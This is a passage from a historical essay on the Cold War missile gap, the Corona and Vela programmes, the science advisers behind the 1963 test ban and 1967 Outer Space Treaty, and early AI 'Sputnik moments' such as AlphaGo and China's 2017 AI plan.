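| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 50–100 | 300 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |

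American analysts' main mistake was to assume that the Soviets would deploy large numbers of the R-7, the rocket that had launched Sputnik. The R-7 was a good rocket but a poor weapon, because its very cold liquid fuel could not stay in the tanks for long and each site needed a huge amount of equipment. The Soviets built only a handful of launchers and worked on smaller missiles instead. The analysts kept seeing R-7 test flights and took them as preparation for a large force.

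Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted this as fact. But a panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, and by August they knew of only 15. They concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort.

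Thomas Gates, who had replaced McElroy as secretary of defense, told Congress in January 1960 that there was no gap. He explained that analysts were now estimating how many missiles the Soviets intended to build instead of how many they could build. Johnson demanded to know why they had changed "the yardstick", and his committees questioned Allen Dulles until after half past five. The new method was better, but a lower forecast based on intentions was easy to mistake for a political excuse.

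The armed services had money at stake. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, made the highest forecasts. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, made the lowest, and theirs were closest to the truth. Self-interest could therefore push an estimate up or down, and the CIA's history of these disputes is not a neutral source. In August 1960 the CIA's director favoured a forecast of 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, more than four times the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

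By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch areas. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyura-Tam, and thought four others possible. CIA analysts calculated that a large programme would need up to half a million construction workers, but found no sign of them. The Air Force replied that the United States had not looked in the right places. Nobody could rule that out without photographing much more of the Soviet Union.

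### What the U-2 and Corona found

The U-2 had photographed the Soviet test ranges but few of the areas where missiles were likely to be. Eisenhower also halted the flights for sixteen months at the height of the dispute because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended on 1 May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers on a flight meant to photograph two suspected ICBM sites, at Plesetsk and Yur'ya.

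In February 1958 Eisenhower had approved a replacement, a secret satellite called Corona that took photographs on film and returned them to Earth in a capsule. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The images were less detailed, but they covered so much ground that analysts could check whole regions instead of a few suspected sites.

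Other evidence explained why the expected missiles were missing. In October 1960 a new type of ICBM exploded at Tyura-Tam, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, and many others. As analysts pieced together the accident, they realised that the Soviets were preparing a successor to the R-7. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, said that Khrushchev was bluffing and had hardly any ICBMs. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles.

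Corona identified more sites that summer, and the September estimate put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. The drafters expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963, close to the eventual 91, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still disagreed. Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead in ICBMs by 1961 and probably by 1959.

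Corona passes the test for risk reduction because it would have been worth funding even if the Soviets were behind, and its pictures helped prove that they were. Eisenhower approved it during the same winter as the missile increases, so the alarm of 1957 led to more than weapons. But the Air Force also used the pictures to choose targets, and the same double use had made a right of overflight difficult to classify in 1955.

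### Why the United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles

Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. When Robert McNamara, his secretary of defense, cast doubt on it in a briefing, Republicans called the gap the "grand deception" of the campaign. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* argued that comparing numbers of ICBMs was pointless, since a country that would not strike first needed a force that could survive a surprise attack.

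That reasoning favoured Minuteman, a solid-fuel ICBM kept ready in a hardened silo. It also meant that the end of the missile gap did not settle how many missiles the United States needed. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended buying more long-range missiles and aircraft in the budget for fiscal 1963. McNamara's planners based their plans on the damage American forces should be able to inflict after absorbing an attack, which they called "assured destruction".

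This standard could have limited the force. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* reported in 1963 that 950 Minuteman missiles would virtually meet it by 1969, even under pessimistic assumptions. Gordon still proposed reaching 1,200 that year, though more slowly than the Pentagon wanted. According to an official comment published by the Office of the Historian, the extra 250 missiles would do fairly little to limit damage to the United States.

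The government built more missiles than it needed partly as insurance. In a memorandum written after July 1963, now at the National Security Archive, an official proposed 1,200 missiles instead of 1,000 so that the government could wait for new intelligence without interrupting construction. SAC also pressed for more, and its commander wanted about 10,000, according to Gresham. Compared with that, McNamara could present the 1,000 that the government finally built as restraint.

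Analysts still expected the Soviet force to grow. In September 1961 they thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable and could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963. American officials had good reason to plan for such a build-up. But silos took time to build, and the same analysts believed they would detect a major construction programme. The United States could have started with a smaller force and added to it if the satellites showed the Soviets were building more.

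### Whether the race was a mistake

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined RAND in the late 1950s to work on nuclear war. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* he recalled believing that the United States was in a "desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent". He and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961 he learned that the Soviets had four ICBMs and the Americans about forty. He reasoned that if Soviet leaders had wanted to disarm the United States, they had let their only opportunity pass, so he had misjudged their intentions as well as the number of missiles they had.

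His figure of four matches the later count of Soviet launchers, but he attributed it to the 1961 estimate, which gave a range of 10 to 25. The United States would have been ahead even at the top of that range.

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl draw on Ellsberg's story to argue that the United States rushed to build ICBMs against a lead that did not exist, and so hastened the day when a president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. They use the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that is "poorly matched to its security environment". A government can make this mistake honestly, because the test is whether the weapons suit the actual danger. Belfield and Ruhl don't claim that every mistaken rush is dangerous. They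 recommend better intelligence and a calmer reading of it.

The facts fit Glaser's idea, but the reasons for the mistake changed over time. Before Corona, officials could not safely dismiss the possibility of a large Soviet force. They can still be faulted for giving too little weight to the low estimates and to the missing construction workers, since British analysts did better with much the same evidence. Ignorance is a weaker excuse after September 1961, when Kennedy's government knew that the gap was in its favour and still planned a much larger force. The false forecasts explain the early hurry much better than they explain the eventual force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

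The Soviet Union was still competing in missiles, even though its leaders had chosen not to build many R-7s. By September 1961 it had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 to 1,100 nautical miles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. It was also testing two new ICBMs.

### The case that part of the build-up made war less likely

The best defence of the build-up starts from the danger the Gaither panel described. When two countries can each destroy the other's bombers on the ground, both have a reason to attack first in a crisis, even if neither wants a war. If one country puts its missiles in submarines its enemy cannot find, the enemy gains much less by attacking. The country with the submarines can also wait to see whether a warning is false, because it will still be able to retaliate if the attack is real.

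Polaris, hardened silos and bombers on alert all helped in this way. They would have been worth having even if the Soviet Union were behind, because a weaker rival might still be tempted to attack exposed bombers. Belfield and Ruhl are right that ICBMs cut the warning time to minutes, but a president with missiles at sea didn't have to decide within those minutes.

This defence does not cover the whole build-up. Thor and Jupiter missiles stood above ground near the Soviet Union, and their crews had to fuel them before launch. They were easy to destroy and therefore most useful to a country that fired first. The defence also does not justify every additional Minuteman. A silo protects the missile inside it, but an enemy also has to consider where the missile is aimed. The Soviet launch sites of 1961 were unprotected, so a large American force could threaten them and give Soviet commanders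 a reason to fire early. The Joint Committee's staff argued in 1976 that larger arsenals had led to a competitive build-up and encouraged planning for limited nuclear war.

The missile programme also helped the United States monitor Soviet weapons, since its Thor rockets launched the Corona spy satellites. Governments could not limit missiles by treaty unless they could count them, and the Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors. Corona let the United States count large launch sites without Soviet permission. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences, and they could check such limits from orbit. But launching satellites did not require a large force of armed missiles, so Corona's success does not justify building a thousand ICBMs.

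### The Soviet response and the Cuban crisis

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, publicly described the strength of American nuclear forces. Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy had edited the speech line by line. Nine days later the Soviets exploded the largest bomb in history, but Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, so the speech did not cause it. Gilpatric had let Khrushchev know that the United States knew he was bluffing, and Khrushchev could not quickly build the ICBMs he had claimed to have.

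In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent medium- and intermediate-range missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union already had many of these missiles, and from Cuba they could reach American cities. He also wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from another invasion, and historians disagree about which motive mattered more. The choice of weapons suggests that the American lead was at least part of the reason, since the Soviets had only 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962. If so, the American build-up had encouraged the kind of risk-taking it was meant to prevent.

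American leaders discovered the missiles in October, and Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. He later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Those who favour survivable forces can point out that he did not have to attack at once to save his own missiles and bombers, which gave the two leaders time to bargain. But the Soviet ICBMs were few and exposed, so waiting was less safe for Khrushchev. The peaceful outcome also depended on judgement and luck, so we cannot tell from it how much the American missiles helped.

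Khrushchev withdrew his missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove the Jupiters from Turkey. The Jupiters left in 1963, and a Polaris submarine in the Mediterranean took over their role. Killian's scientists had wanted to end the Jupiter program five years earlier.

The Soviet Union then built a much larger ICBM force. The official comment on Minuteman assumed 1,100 Soviet launchers and predicted that the Soviets would harden and disperse them whether the United States had 950 Minuteman missiles or 1,200. Hardening gave Soviet commanders less reason to fire early in a crisis, but it also left both countries with far more warheads to use if a war began.

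## Arms control that grew from the same shock, 1958 to 1967

Sputnik led Eisenhower to move Killian's scientists into the White House, where they studied whether the United States could safely stop testing nuclear weapons. Within a year some of them were in Geneva, working out with Soviet scientists how to detect a secret test. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that ended their tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. People had demanded a test ban before Sputnik, and the governments agreed on one only after they had come close to war over Cuba, so the satellite may not have led to the treaty. If it did, the alarm of 1957 produced protective measures as well as competition.

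### How Eisenhower got a second opinion

Until the autumn of 1957, Eisenhower heard about nuclear testing mainly from people who wanted it to continue. Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs. In *Interview with James Killian* (War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, 1986), Killian recalled that the only science advice the president was really getting came through Strauss, who was "very protective" of the atom bomb. In June 1957 Strauss brought the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller to the White House, where they said a few more years of tests would give them bombs with almost no fallout. Eisenhower was already interested in a test ban, but he had no scientists of his own to assess this claim.

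Many physicists disagreed with Teller but had little access to the president. According to a guide to the advisory committee's papers, published by LexisNexis, scientists had lost influence before Sputnik. They had quarrelled bitterly over Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, who lost his security clearance in 1954, and had spread their advice across too many government committees.

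According to the Eisenhower Library's *Office of Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, the president transferred the committee from the Office of Defense Mobilization to the White House on 21 November 1957. Killian reported directly to Eisenhower and could set up a panel on almost any technical question. Strauss stayed at the Atomic Energy Commission until the middle of 1958 and continued to argue against a ban, but Eisenhower could now ask someone else whether Strauss was right. Killian was describing his own importance nearly thirty years later, but the committee's record supports his account.

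### What the committee worked on

In May 1959 David Beckler, the executive officer of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), drew up a secret list of its major actions over the previous eighteen months. The table sorts the list's 37 entries by subject.

| Subject | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and defence | 14 | Missiles, submarine detection, chemical and biological warfare |
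| Arms limitation | 10 | Nuclear tests, rocket tests, surprise attack |
| Space | 3 | The plan for a civilian agency, the chances of Vanguard |
| Other science and policy | 9 | Education, particle accelerators, the Voice of America |
| Still secret | 1 | – |

The count is only a rough guide to how the scientists spent their time. The single entry on missiles covers about a dozen reports and meetings, while six of the arms-limitation entries cover one subject, nuclear testing, at successive stages. Some of the military work also reduced risk, such as the panels on early warning. The scientists advised restraint on other military projects. In February 1958, for example, one panel agreed with earlier studies that nobody could yet build the nuclear-powered aircraft the Air Force wanted. Still, more than a quarter of the entries concern arms limitation, which is a lot for a committee that Eisenhower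 had promoted in response to a Soviet rocket.

The first entry on the list concerned a proposal by the physicist Nicholas Christofilos. He had suggested that a nuclear explosion high above the Earth would trap fast electrons in the Earth's magnetic field, with possible military uses. At PSAC's suggestion, 25 scientists spent part of February 1958 studying the idea and recommended trying it. ARPA ran the experiment, called Argus, in August and September. PSAC was therefore promoting nuclear explosions in space while some of its members were planning how to detect them.

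One of the committee's studies shows why arms control could not simply ban the rockets that had caused the alarm. In January 1958 the National Security Council asked whether anyone could monitor a ban on testing long-range rockets. A group under the chemist George Kistiakowsky reported in March that instruments could almost certainly detect a large rocket as it left the atmosphere. But it would be very hard to tell a military launch from a peaceful one, and peaceful launches could teach engineers how to build missiles. Korolev had launched a satellite on an R-7, a rocket designed as a missile. A ban on all large national rocket tests would have avoided this problem, but it would also have ended the space programmes, and the Soviets could still have built a missile force if they had already developed an ICBM. The Council had better prospects with a ban on nuclear tests.

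### From the Bethe panel to the moratorium

Early in January 1958, a PSAC panel on disarmament asked the Council for studies of what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose under a test ban, and whether monitors could detect cheating. Eisenhower ordered the studies after the Council met on 6 January, three months after Sputnik.

Hans Bethe chaired the group that did it. The notes to the Foreign Relations of the United States' *Arms Control and Disarmament* name the other members, who included Harold Brown from the weapons laboratory at Livermore, two scientists from Los Alamos, a brigadier general from the Atomic Energy Commission, several people from the Air Force and the Defense Department, and an official from the CIA. They designed bombs, planned their use or spied on foreign tests, and were hardly campaigners. They kept to the technical questions and delivered their report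 on 28 March without recommendations. Three days later the Soviet Union, which had just completed a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if others did.

PSAC met from 8 to 10 April at Ramey Air Force Base in Puerto Rico and drew the conclusion that Bethe's group had left open. It decided that ending tests would leave the United States technically superior for at least several years, "a position which could not otherwise be maintained". The scientists wanted an agreement as soon as possible after the United States finished Hardtack, the test series planned for that summer.

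A test ban counts as risk reduction, because fallout harms people whichever country has the better bombs. Yet PSAC's main technical argument in Puerto Rico was that a ban would preserve an American lead. Strauss and Teller were telling Eisenhower that a ban would endanger the country, and this argument let the committee reply that continued testing was the greater danger. But Soviet scientists who accepted the same reasoning would have had good reason to keep testing until they caught up.

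Eisenhower and Khrushchev exchanged letters that spring and agreed to let their scientists discuss detection first. The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva in July. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories led the American delegation, which included two other PSAC members. On 21 August the Western and communist experts agreed on a plan for about 170 land stations and ten ships to detect explosions worldwide. They thought this system could identify most underground explosions of at least five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb, if inspectors could visit the sites of doubtful signals.

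The next day Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once political talks began. The talks opened on 31 October, and after two last Soviet explosions in early November the three nuclear powers stopped testing. The moratorium had no treaty and no inspectors. It lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed two weeks later.

### The data that upset the estimates

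Explosions in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect from their sound, flash and the radioactive debris that drifted across borders. Underground tests were harder to identify because they had to be distinguished from thousands of earthquakes a year. The experts hoped to do this using the direction of the first ground movement. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so every station should register a push. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations register a push and others a pull.

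The experts had relied mainly on a single underground explosion, Rainier, which the United States set off in Nevada two weeks before Sputnik. In September and October 1958, the United States rushed through another test series, Hardtack II, before the moratorium began. Several of its explosions were underground, and their signals were weaker than the experts had predicted, so an explosion of a given size looked like a smaller earthquake. Since small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, monitors would have many more suspicious events to rule out. The direction of the ground's first movement was also harder to read at distant stations.

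Killian asked the Defense Department to have senior seismologists check the new data, and the White House published their conclusions on 5 January 1959. The Soviet delegates in Geneva at first refused to reopen what the experts had settled, and some suspected a pretext. Their suspicion was understandable, because the Air Force had analysed the data and few people in the Air Force wanted a ban. But the seismologists had confirmed the problem, and publishing it hurt a negotiation that PSAC itself had recommended.

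On 28 December 1958 Killian appointed a panel to find ways to repair the system. Its chairman was Lloyd Berkner, who had proposed the International Geophysical Year at the meeting in Maryland in 1950. The fourteen-member panel concluded that better equipment could restore most of the capability the experts had expected. It also considered how a country might cheat by setting off a bomb in a very large underground cavity, where the pressure would spread over the walls without crushing the rock. The explosion would then shake the ground much less, which seismologists call decoupling. The panel thought that deliberate concealment could make the signal ten times weaker, and in theory weaker still. A separate panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky studied tests in space and found that a country with enough money might hide an explosion of up to a few hundred kilotons there.

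Both panels expected such concealment to be very expensive. This mattered to Killian. At the end of March 1959, he told the president in *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower* that no monitoring system would be perfect and that the most it might do was make evasion "very costly and very uncertain". On this view, a test ban needed only a high enough chance of detection that a government would not think cheating worthwhile. Opponents of a ban could reply that one undetected series of tests might produce an important new weapon, and nobody could prove them wrong.

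Killian suggested a smaller agreement in which the governments would first ban tests in the atmosphere, then extend the ban underground and into space as detection improved. An atmospheric ban would need few inspectors or none, so it would not raise Soviet fears of spying. Killian first wanted to know how it would affect American weapons, especially missile defence. Eisenhower offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests in April, and Khrushchev turned it down. Four years later the two countries signed a very similar agreement.

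The memorandum went beyond testing. Killian, Eisenhower's chief adviser on the missile race, saw "little opportunity" to reach a stable condition through military technology alone, because each new weapon led to a countermeasure, which led to another weapon. More complicated systems and shorter warning times would also make an accidental war more likely. He still wanted the United States to stay ahead and favored limits that would not weaken it relative to the Soviets.

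### How Vela worked

Berkner and Panofsky had both asked for intensive research on detection. On 23 April 1959 Killian, Quarles and John McCone, Strauss's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, agreed that the Defense Department should take charge of it. The secretary of defense gave the job to ARPA on 2 September. Herbert York, by then the Pentagon's head of research, told ARPA's historians that he and Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor in the White House, personally kept the moratorium going in 1959 and 1960 by "knocking down" claims that the Russians were secretly testing. York admitted that he may have exaggerated. But he controlled ARPA, and it was useful to him because it did not depend on the Atomic Energy Commission or an armed service.

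The Air Force already ran a secret system for detecting foreign tests, and its experts knew much more about the subject than ARPA did. They drafted most of the new programme and expected to manage it. The government chose ARPA because the work had to be public to support a treaty, and because Eisenhower wanted a system that did not rely on American intelligence. The Air Force office became ARPA's agent and resented it. For years it was reluctant to share classified data that ARPA's staff needed to avoid repeating old work.

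General Austin Betts, ARPA's director at the time, remembered Kistiakowsky saying at a meeting in April 1960 that Eisenhower wanted better detection, not just a study of its limits. The president was especially interested in unmanned stations, and he wanted the Soviets to be able to see the results. The government announced the programme, called Vela, on 7 May 1960. The same day, Khrushchev revealed that the Soviets had captured the U-2's pilot alive. The summit at which the leaders had hoped to settle the test ban collapsed nine days later.

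The largest part of the programme, Vela Uniform, dealt with underground tests. ARPA paid for 125 standard seismographs for existing stations in about forty countries, and sent repairmen about every six months to keep them calibrated. Until then, stations had used different instruments, so scientists could not easily compare their records. ARPA also paid for nuclear and chemical explosions in salt, hard rock and other ground, because the strength of a signal depends heavily on the rock around the bomb. Other researchers tested the Geneva stations, studied decoupling, and looked for ways inspectors on foot could find the site of an explosion.

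Universities and observatories owned the stations in the standard network, and anyone could use the records. It was not a system for policing a treaty. One of Vela's later directors admired the "intellectual daring" of a project that looked like "the dullest thing you can imagine". Seismologists used the records to locate earthquakes much more precisely, and in the late 1960s these locations gave them some of their best evidence that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. According to DARPA's *Vela*, the agency also held workshops and paid for research abroad. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts the total spent on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, much of it for building and running large arrays of instruments. Seismology had been too small a field to warn the negotiators in 1958, but it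 grew large within a few years.

Vela Sierra used ground instruments to look for high-altitude explosions by their light, radio waves and effects on the upper air. Vela Hotel put detectors on satellites. York doubted that Vela Hotel was worth the money. He thought its supporters had grossly underestimated the cost, and he called it nonsense to imagine the Soviets testing behind the Moon or the Sun. In March 1960 a joint working group proposed a four-year, $100 million programme, and in November the secretary of defense approved a much smaller one.

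York was wrong about the cost. The first pair of satellites went up in October 1963 and lasted so long that the Air Force could save $26 million on the rest of the programme. TRW, which built them, had a contract that paid bonuses for good performance, including $100,000 for a long life in orbit, and it earned that bonus in full at the first attempt. ARPA used the extra time to improve the later satellites. These could also observe explosions in the atmosphere, so the United States used them to gather intelligence on French and Chinese tests as well as to monitor the treaty. The detectors also picked up previously unknown bursts of gamma rays from distant space.

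### Surprise attack and a permanent agency

The Surprise Attack Conference of November and December 1958 was much less successful. That June, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had asked PSAC for a preliminary look at how two hostile countries might reassure each other that neither was about to attack. A few members discussed it for two days and warned him that the question was not purely technical. Eisenhower then ordered a careful study. Kistiakowsky's interagency group and a PSAC panel both reported a month later, on 15 August.

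William Foster, who had helped lead the Gaither panel, headed the American delegation to Geneva. The Western experts wanted to discuss how observers could watch airfields, missile sites and troops. The Soviet side wanted to discuss political steps as well, including cuts in forces and limits on nuclear weapons in Germany. The two sides could not agree on what the conference was for, and it broke up after five weeks. Killian called it a small but important beginning and blamed the failure partly on hurried American preparation. Better preparation would have helped, but it would not have settled that disagreement. Talks on test detection had gone further because they dealt with a narrower question, which scientists could answer with measurements.

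The experience led PSAC to ask for a sustained programme of research on arms limitation. In *Memorandum From Killian to Gray*, addressed to Eisenhower's national security adviser, the committee expressed deep concern that no organisation in the government was studying arms limitation systematically and continuously. Killian also sent the recommendation to Christian Herter, explaining in *Letter From Killian to Herter* that it came from the scientists' experience of supporting the talks on tests and surprise attack. The State Department set up a small disarmament office in 1960, and in September 1961 Kennedy signed a law that created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, with William Foster as its first director.

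PSAC had not suggested how the government should organise the research. Hubert Humphrey and other Democrats in Congress had campaigned for a separate agency, and Kennedy had promised one. The new agency filled the gap that the scientists had identified in March 1959. Congress authorised up to $10 million for its first two years. It could commission research and draft treaties, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission still had much more money and more supporters in Congress.

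### The treaties of 1963 and 1967

Detection was still holding up a complete test ban when Kennedy took office. In 1962 early results from Vela suggested that fewer Soviet earthquakes would look like explosions than scientists had feared, and the United States asked for fewer inspections. By early 1963 it wanted seven a year, and Khrushchev offered three. The two countries' scientists were closer to agreement than they had ever been, but Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, and many senators thought even seven inspections were too few.

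That summer the governments stopped trying to ban underground tests and banned all others. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, call the result the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War. Negotiators initialled it in Moscow on 25 July 1963, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. Each country could use its own instruments to check that the others complied, so none had to admit inspectors.

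The three countries stopped adding to the fallout in the atmosphere, although France and China did not sign and continued to test there. But the treaty did not slow the development of weapons much. Most American nuclear tests took place after 1963, and all of those were underground. To win votes in the Senate, Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff a vigorous underground programme, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better detection. The first three promises kept the bomb designers at work, and the last helped Vela.

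The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 owed more to satellites and required less of the governments. They agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon, build military bases there, or claim any part of space as territory. PSAC had supported cooperation with the Soviets in space as early as September 1958, when it endorsed a State Department list of nine possible areas. Its scientists had also argued, in their pamphlet on space that March, that the Earth was a better place for weapons than orbit. By 1967 military planners on both sides largely agreed, which made the promise easy to give. The treaty did not restrict reconnaissance satellites or missiles that only pass through space on their way to a target.

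The Outer Space Treaty was still worth having. Roy Johnson's staff at ARPA had once wanted orbiting weapons and a base on the Moon, and a later government might have revived such plans out of fear that the other side was doing the same. An early promise that requires giving up little can be easier to keep than one that requires both sides to give up a weapon they have already built.

### How much of this came from Sputnik

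The demand for a test ban came from concern about fallout and began before Sputnik. In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and within weeks Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, called for a halt to testing. Adlai Stevenson made testing an issue in the 1956 American election. In spring 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling collected the signatures of about 2,000 American scientists against the tests, and disarmament talks in London also dealt with testing that year. The National Academy of Sciences had begun studying the biological effects of radiation around 1956, and PSAC asked it to update those studies in March 1959.

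Sputnik did not produce the 1963 test ban treaty either. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shown Kennedy and Khrushchev how quickly they could lose control of a confrontation, and both wanted something to show that they could cooperate. Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the treaty. Killian's memorandum had contained almost the same terms in 1959, but Khrushchev would not have accepted them then. Sputnik may have contributed to the Cuban crisis, through the missile build-up and Khrushchev's bluff, but that is not a good reason to credit it with the treaty.

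Between the protests and the treaty, however, Sputnik made a difference. Eisenhower had left the advisory committee in an obscure office for almost five years, but he moved it into the White House seven weeks after the launch. This gave him advisers who could contradict Strauss, and within two months of the move he ordered the first serious study of a ban. The advisers took part in the Geneva talks, and their panels led to Vela. Eisenhower might have found such advisers without Sputnik, since he already wanted a ban and had known Killian for years. The Soviet announcement of March 1958 would also have forced him to respond in some way.

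Most of the new knowledge, however, concerned underground tests, which the treaty did not ban. The governments could have monitored a ban on atmospheric tests fairly well with what they knew in 1958. Vela's seismographs became more important for later agreements, such as the 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests. Sputnik deserves a good deal of credit for the research on verification, some for the negotiations, and only a little for the decision to sign. It deserves nearly all of the credit for the Outer Space Treaty, because without satellites there would have been little to negotiate about.

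Jacobson and Stein's history suggests that Sputnik could encourage both weapons and talks because American policy had contained both impulses since 1945. American policymakers felt they could not do without nuclear weapons, yet they disliked depending on them and kept looking for ways to control them. Sputnik brought new advocates to both weapons and arms control, and some, like Killian and Foster, supported both.

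### Comparing the money

Budgets are a rough way to compare the two efforts. The table gives them for fiscal 1961, before Kennedy decided to go to the Moon, and fiscal 1963, when the test-ban talks were nearly over.

| Programme | Fiscal 1961 ($ million) | Fiscal 1963 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | 744 | 2,552 |
| Missiles | At least 1,400 | At least 1,400 |
| Vela | About 66 | About 70 |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Not yet founded | At most 10 |

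Some of these figures are approximate. The missile figure is what the government spent in 1957, before the build-up, so it is too low for both years. The 1961 figure for Vela is the annual spending rate of its underground branch alone. The 1963 figure comes from ARPA's history, which describes another project's $23.4 million budget as a third the size of Vela's. The disarmament agency cannot have spent more in 1963 than Congress had authorised for its first two years combined.

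In 1961 NASA spent about 11 times as much as Vela. In 1963 it spent at least 32 times as much as Vela and the disarmament agency combined. Adding missile spending to NASA's raises the ratios to at least 32 to one in 1961 and 49 to one in 1963. The ratios grew between those years because NASA's budget more than tripled while Vela's hardly changed. The gap is wider still for seismology over a longer period, since in less than two weeks of 1966 NASA spent as much as seismology's whole budget before 1970.

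These ratios are good evidence of what Congress and two presidents were willing to pay for, and no reasonable correction would change them much. Some of the missile money bought submarines and silos that could survive an attack, and some of NASA's money paid for weather satellites and other science that had little to do with the Soviets. Vela also collected intelligence. But if half of the 1963 spending on NASA and missiles had been for purposes other than racing the Soviets, the ratio would still be about 25 to one.

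But a ratio of budgets is a poor measure of how much each side achieved. A Moon rocket costs far more than a seismograph, however important either may be. A treaty costs almost nothing to sign, yet the ban on atmospheric tests probably protected more people than many programmes with a hundred times Vela's budget. The figures also don't show how seriously ARPA took the work. Vela accounted for more than a quarter of the agency's programme in 1963 and was more than half the size of its research on missile defence.

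In 1958 a shortage of money clearly held back risk reduction. The experts went to Geneva with evidence from one underground explosion, and the delegation on surprise attack had a few months to prepare. A few million dollars for seismology two or three years earlier might have spared the negotiators the shock of Hardtack II. By 1963 Vela had enough money to do its work, and the remaining dispute was over four inspections a year. More seismographs would have reduced the need for those inspections, but they could not make Khrushchev willing to admit the inspectors or the Senate willing to do without them.

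## AI's Sputnik moments, 2016 to 2025

The first AI event to become widely known as a Sputnik moment startled China, not the United States. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, a nineteen-year-old from China and the best player in the world, by three games to none. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, called Ke's defeat China's "Sputnik moment" in his book *AI Superpowers*. The Star Tribune's review of the book, *Business bookshelf* (2018), dates the moment to 27 May 2017, the day of the last game.

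### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

That July, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The council wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its targets for the size of the core AI industry were 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 1 trillion in 2030 (about $22 billion and $148 billion at the time). According to UNAM's *AI Superpowers*, a Spanish-language summary of Lee's book, China accounted for almost half of the world's venture investment in AI that year.

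Ke Jie's defeat cannot have caused the plan by itself, because officials were working on it before the match. Government departments had issued a three-year programme for AI in May 2016, and Premier Li Keqiang had promised support for the field in March 2017. The editors who introduced Lee's chapter for the Asia Society wrote that AI had been part of Chinese strategy for years, backed by billions of dollars. The authorities also stopped Chinese websites from showing the match live, which fits poorly with the idea that it was a national wake-up call.

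The defeat of Lee Sedol a year earlier is a better candidate for a Sputnik moment. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told the *New York Times* in July 2017 that the match had deeply impressed politicians. AlphaGo probably helped Chinese planners win support, as Sputnik had helped the sponsors of the education act. Kai-Fu Lee also invests in Chinese AI companies, so he had reason to tell a stirring story about their origins.

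The plan was mostly competitive, because it aimed for China to lead the world in AI. But it also called for China to have its first AI laws, ethical rules and ways of assessing AI safety by 2025, which would have been useful even if China never took the lead.

### The American commission of 2021

Americans in turn took the Chinese plan as a warning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank used a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* to describe a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

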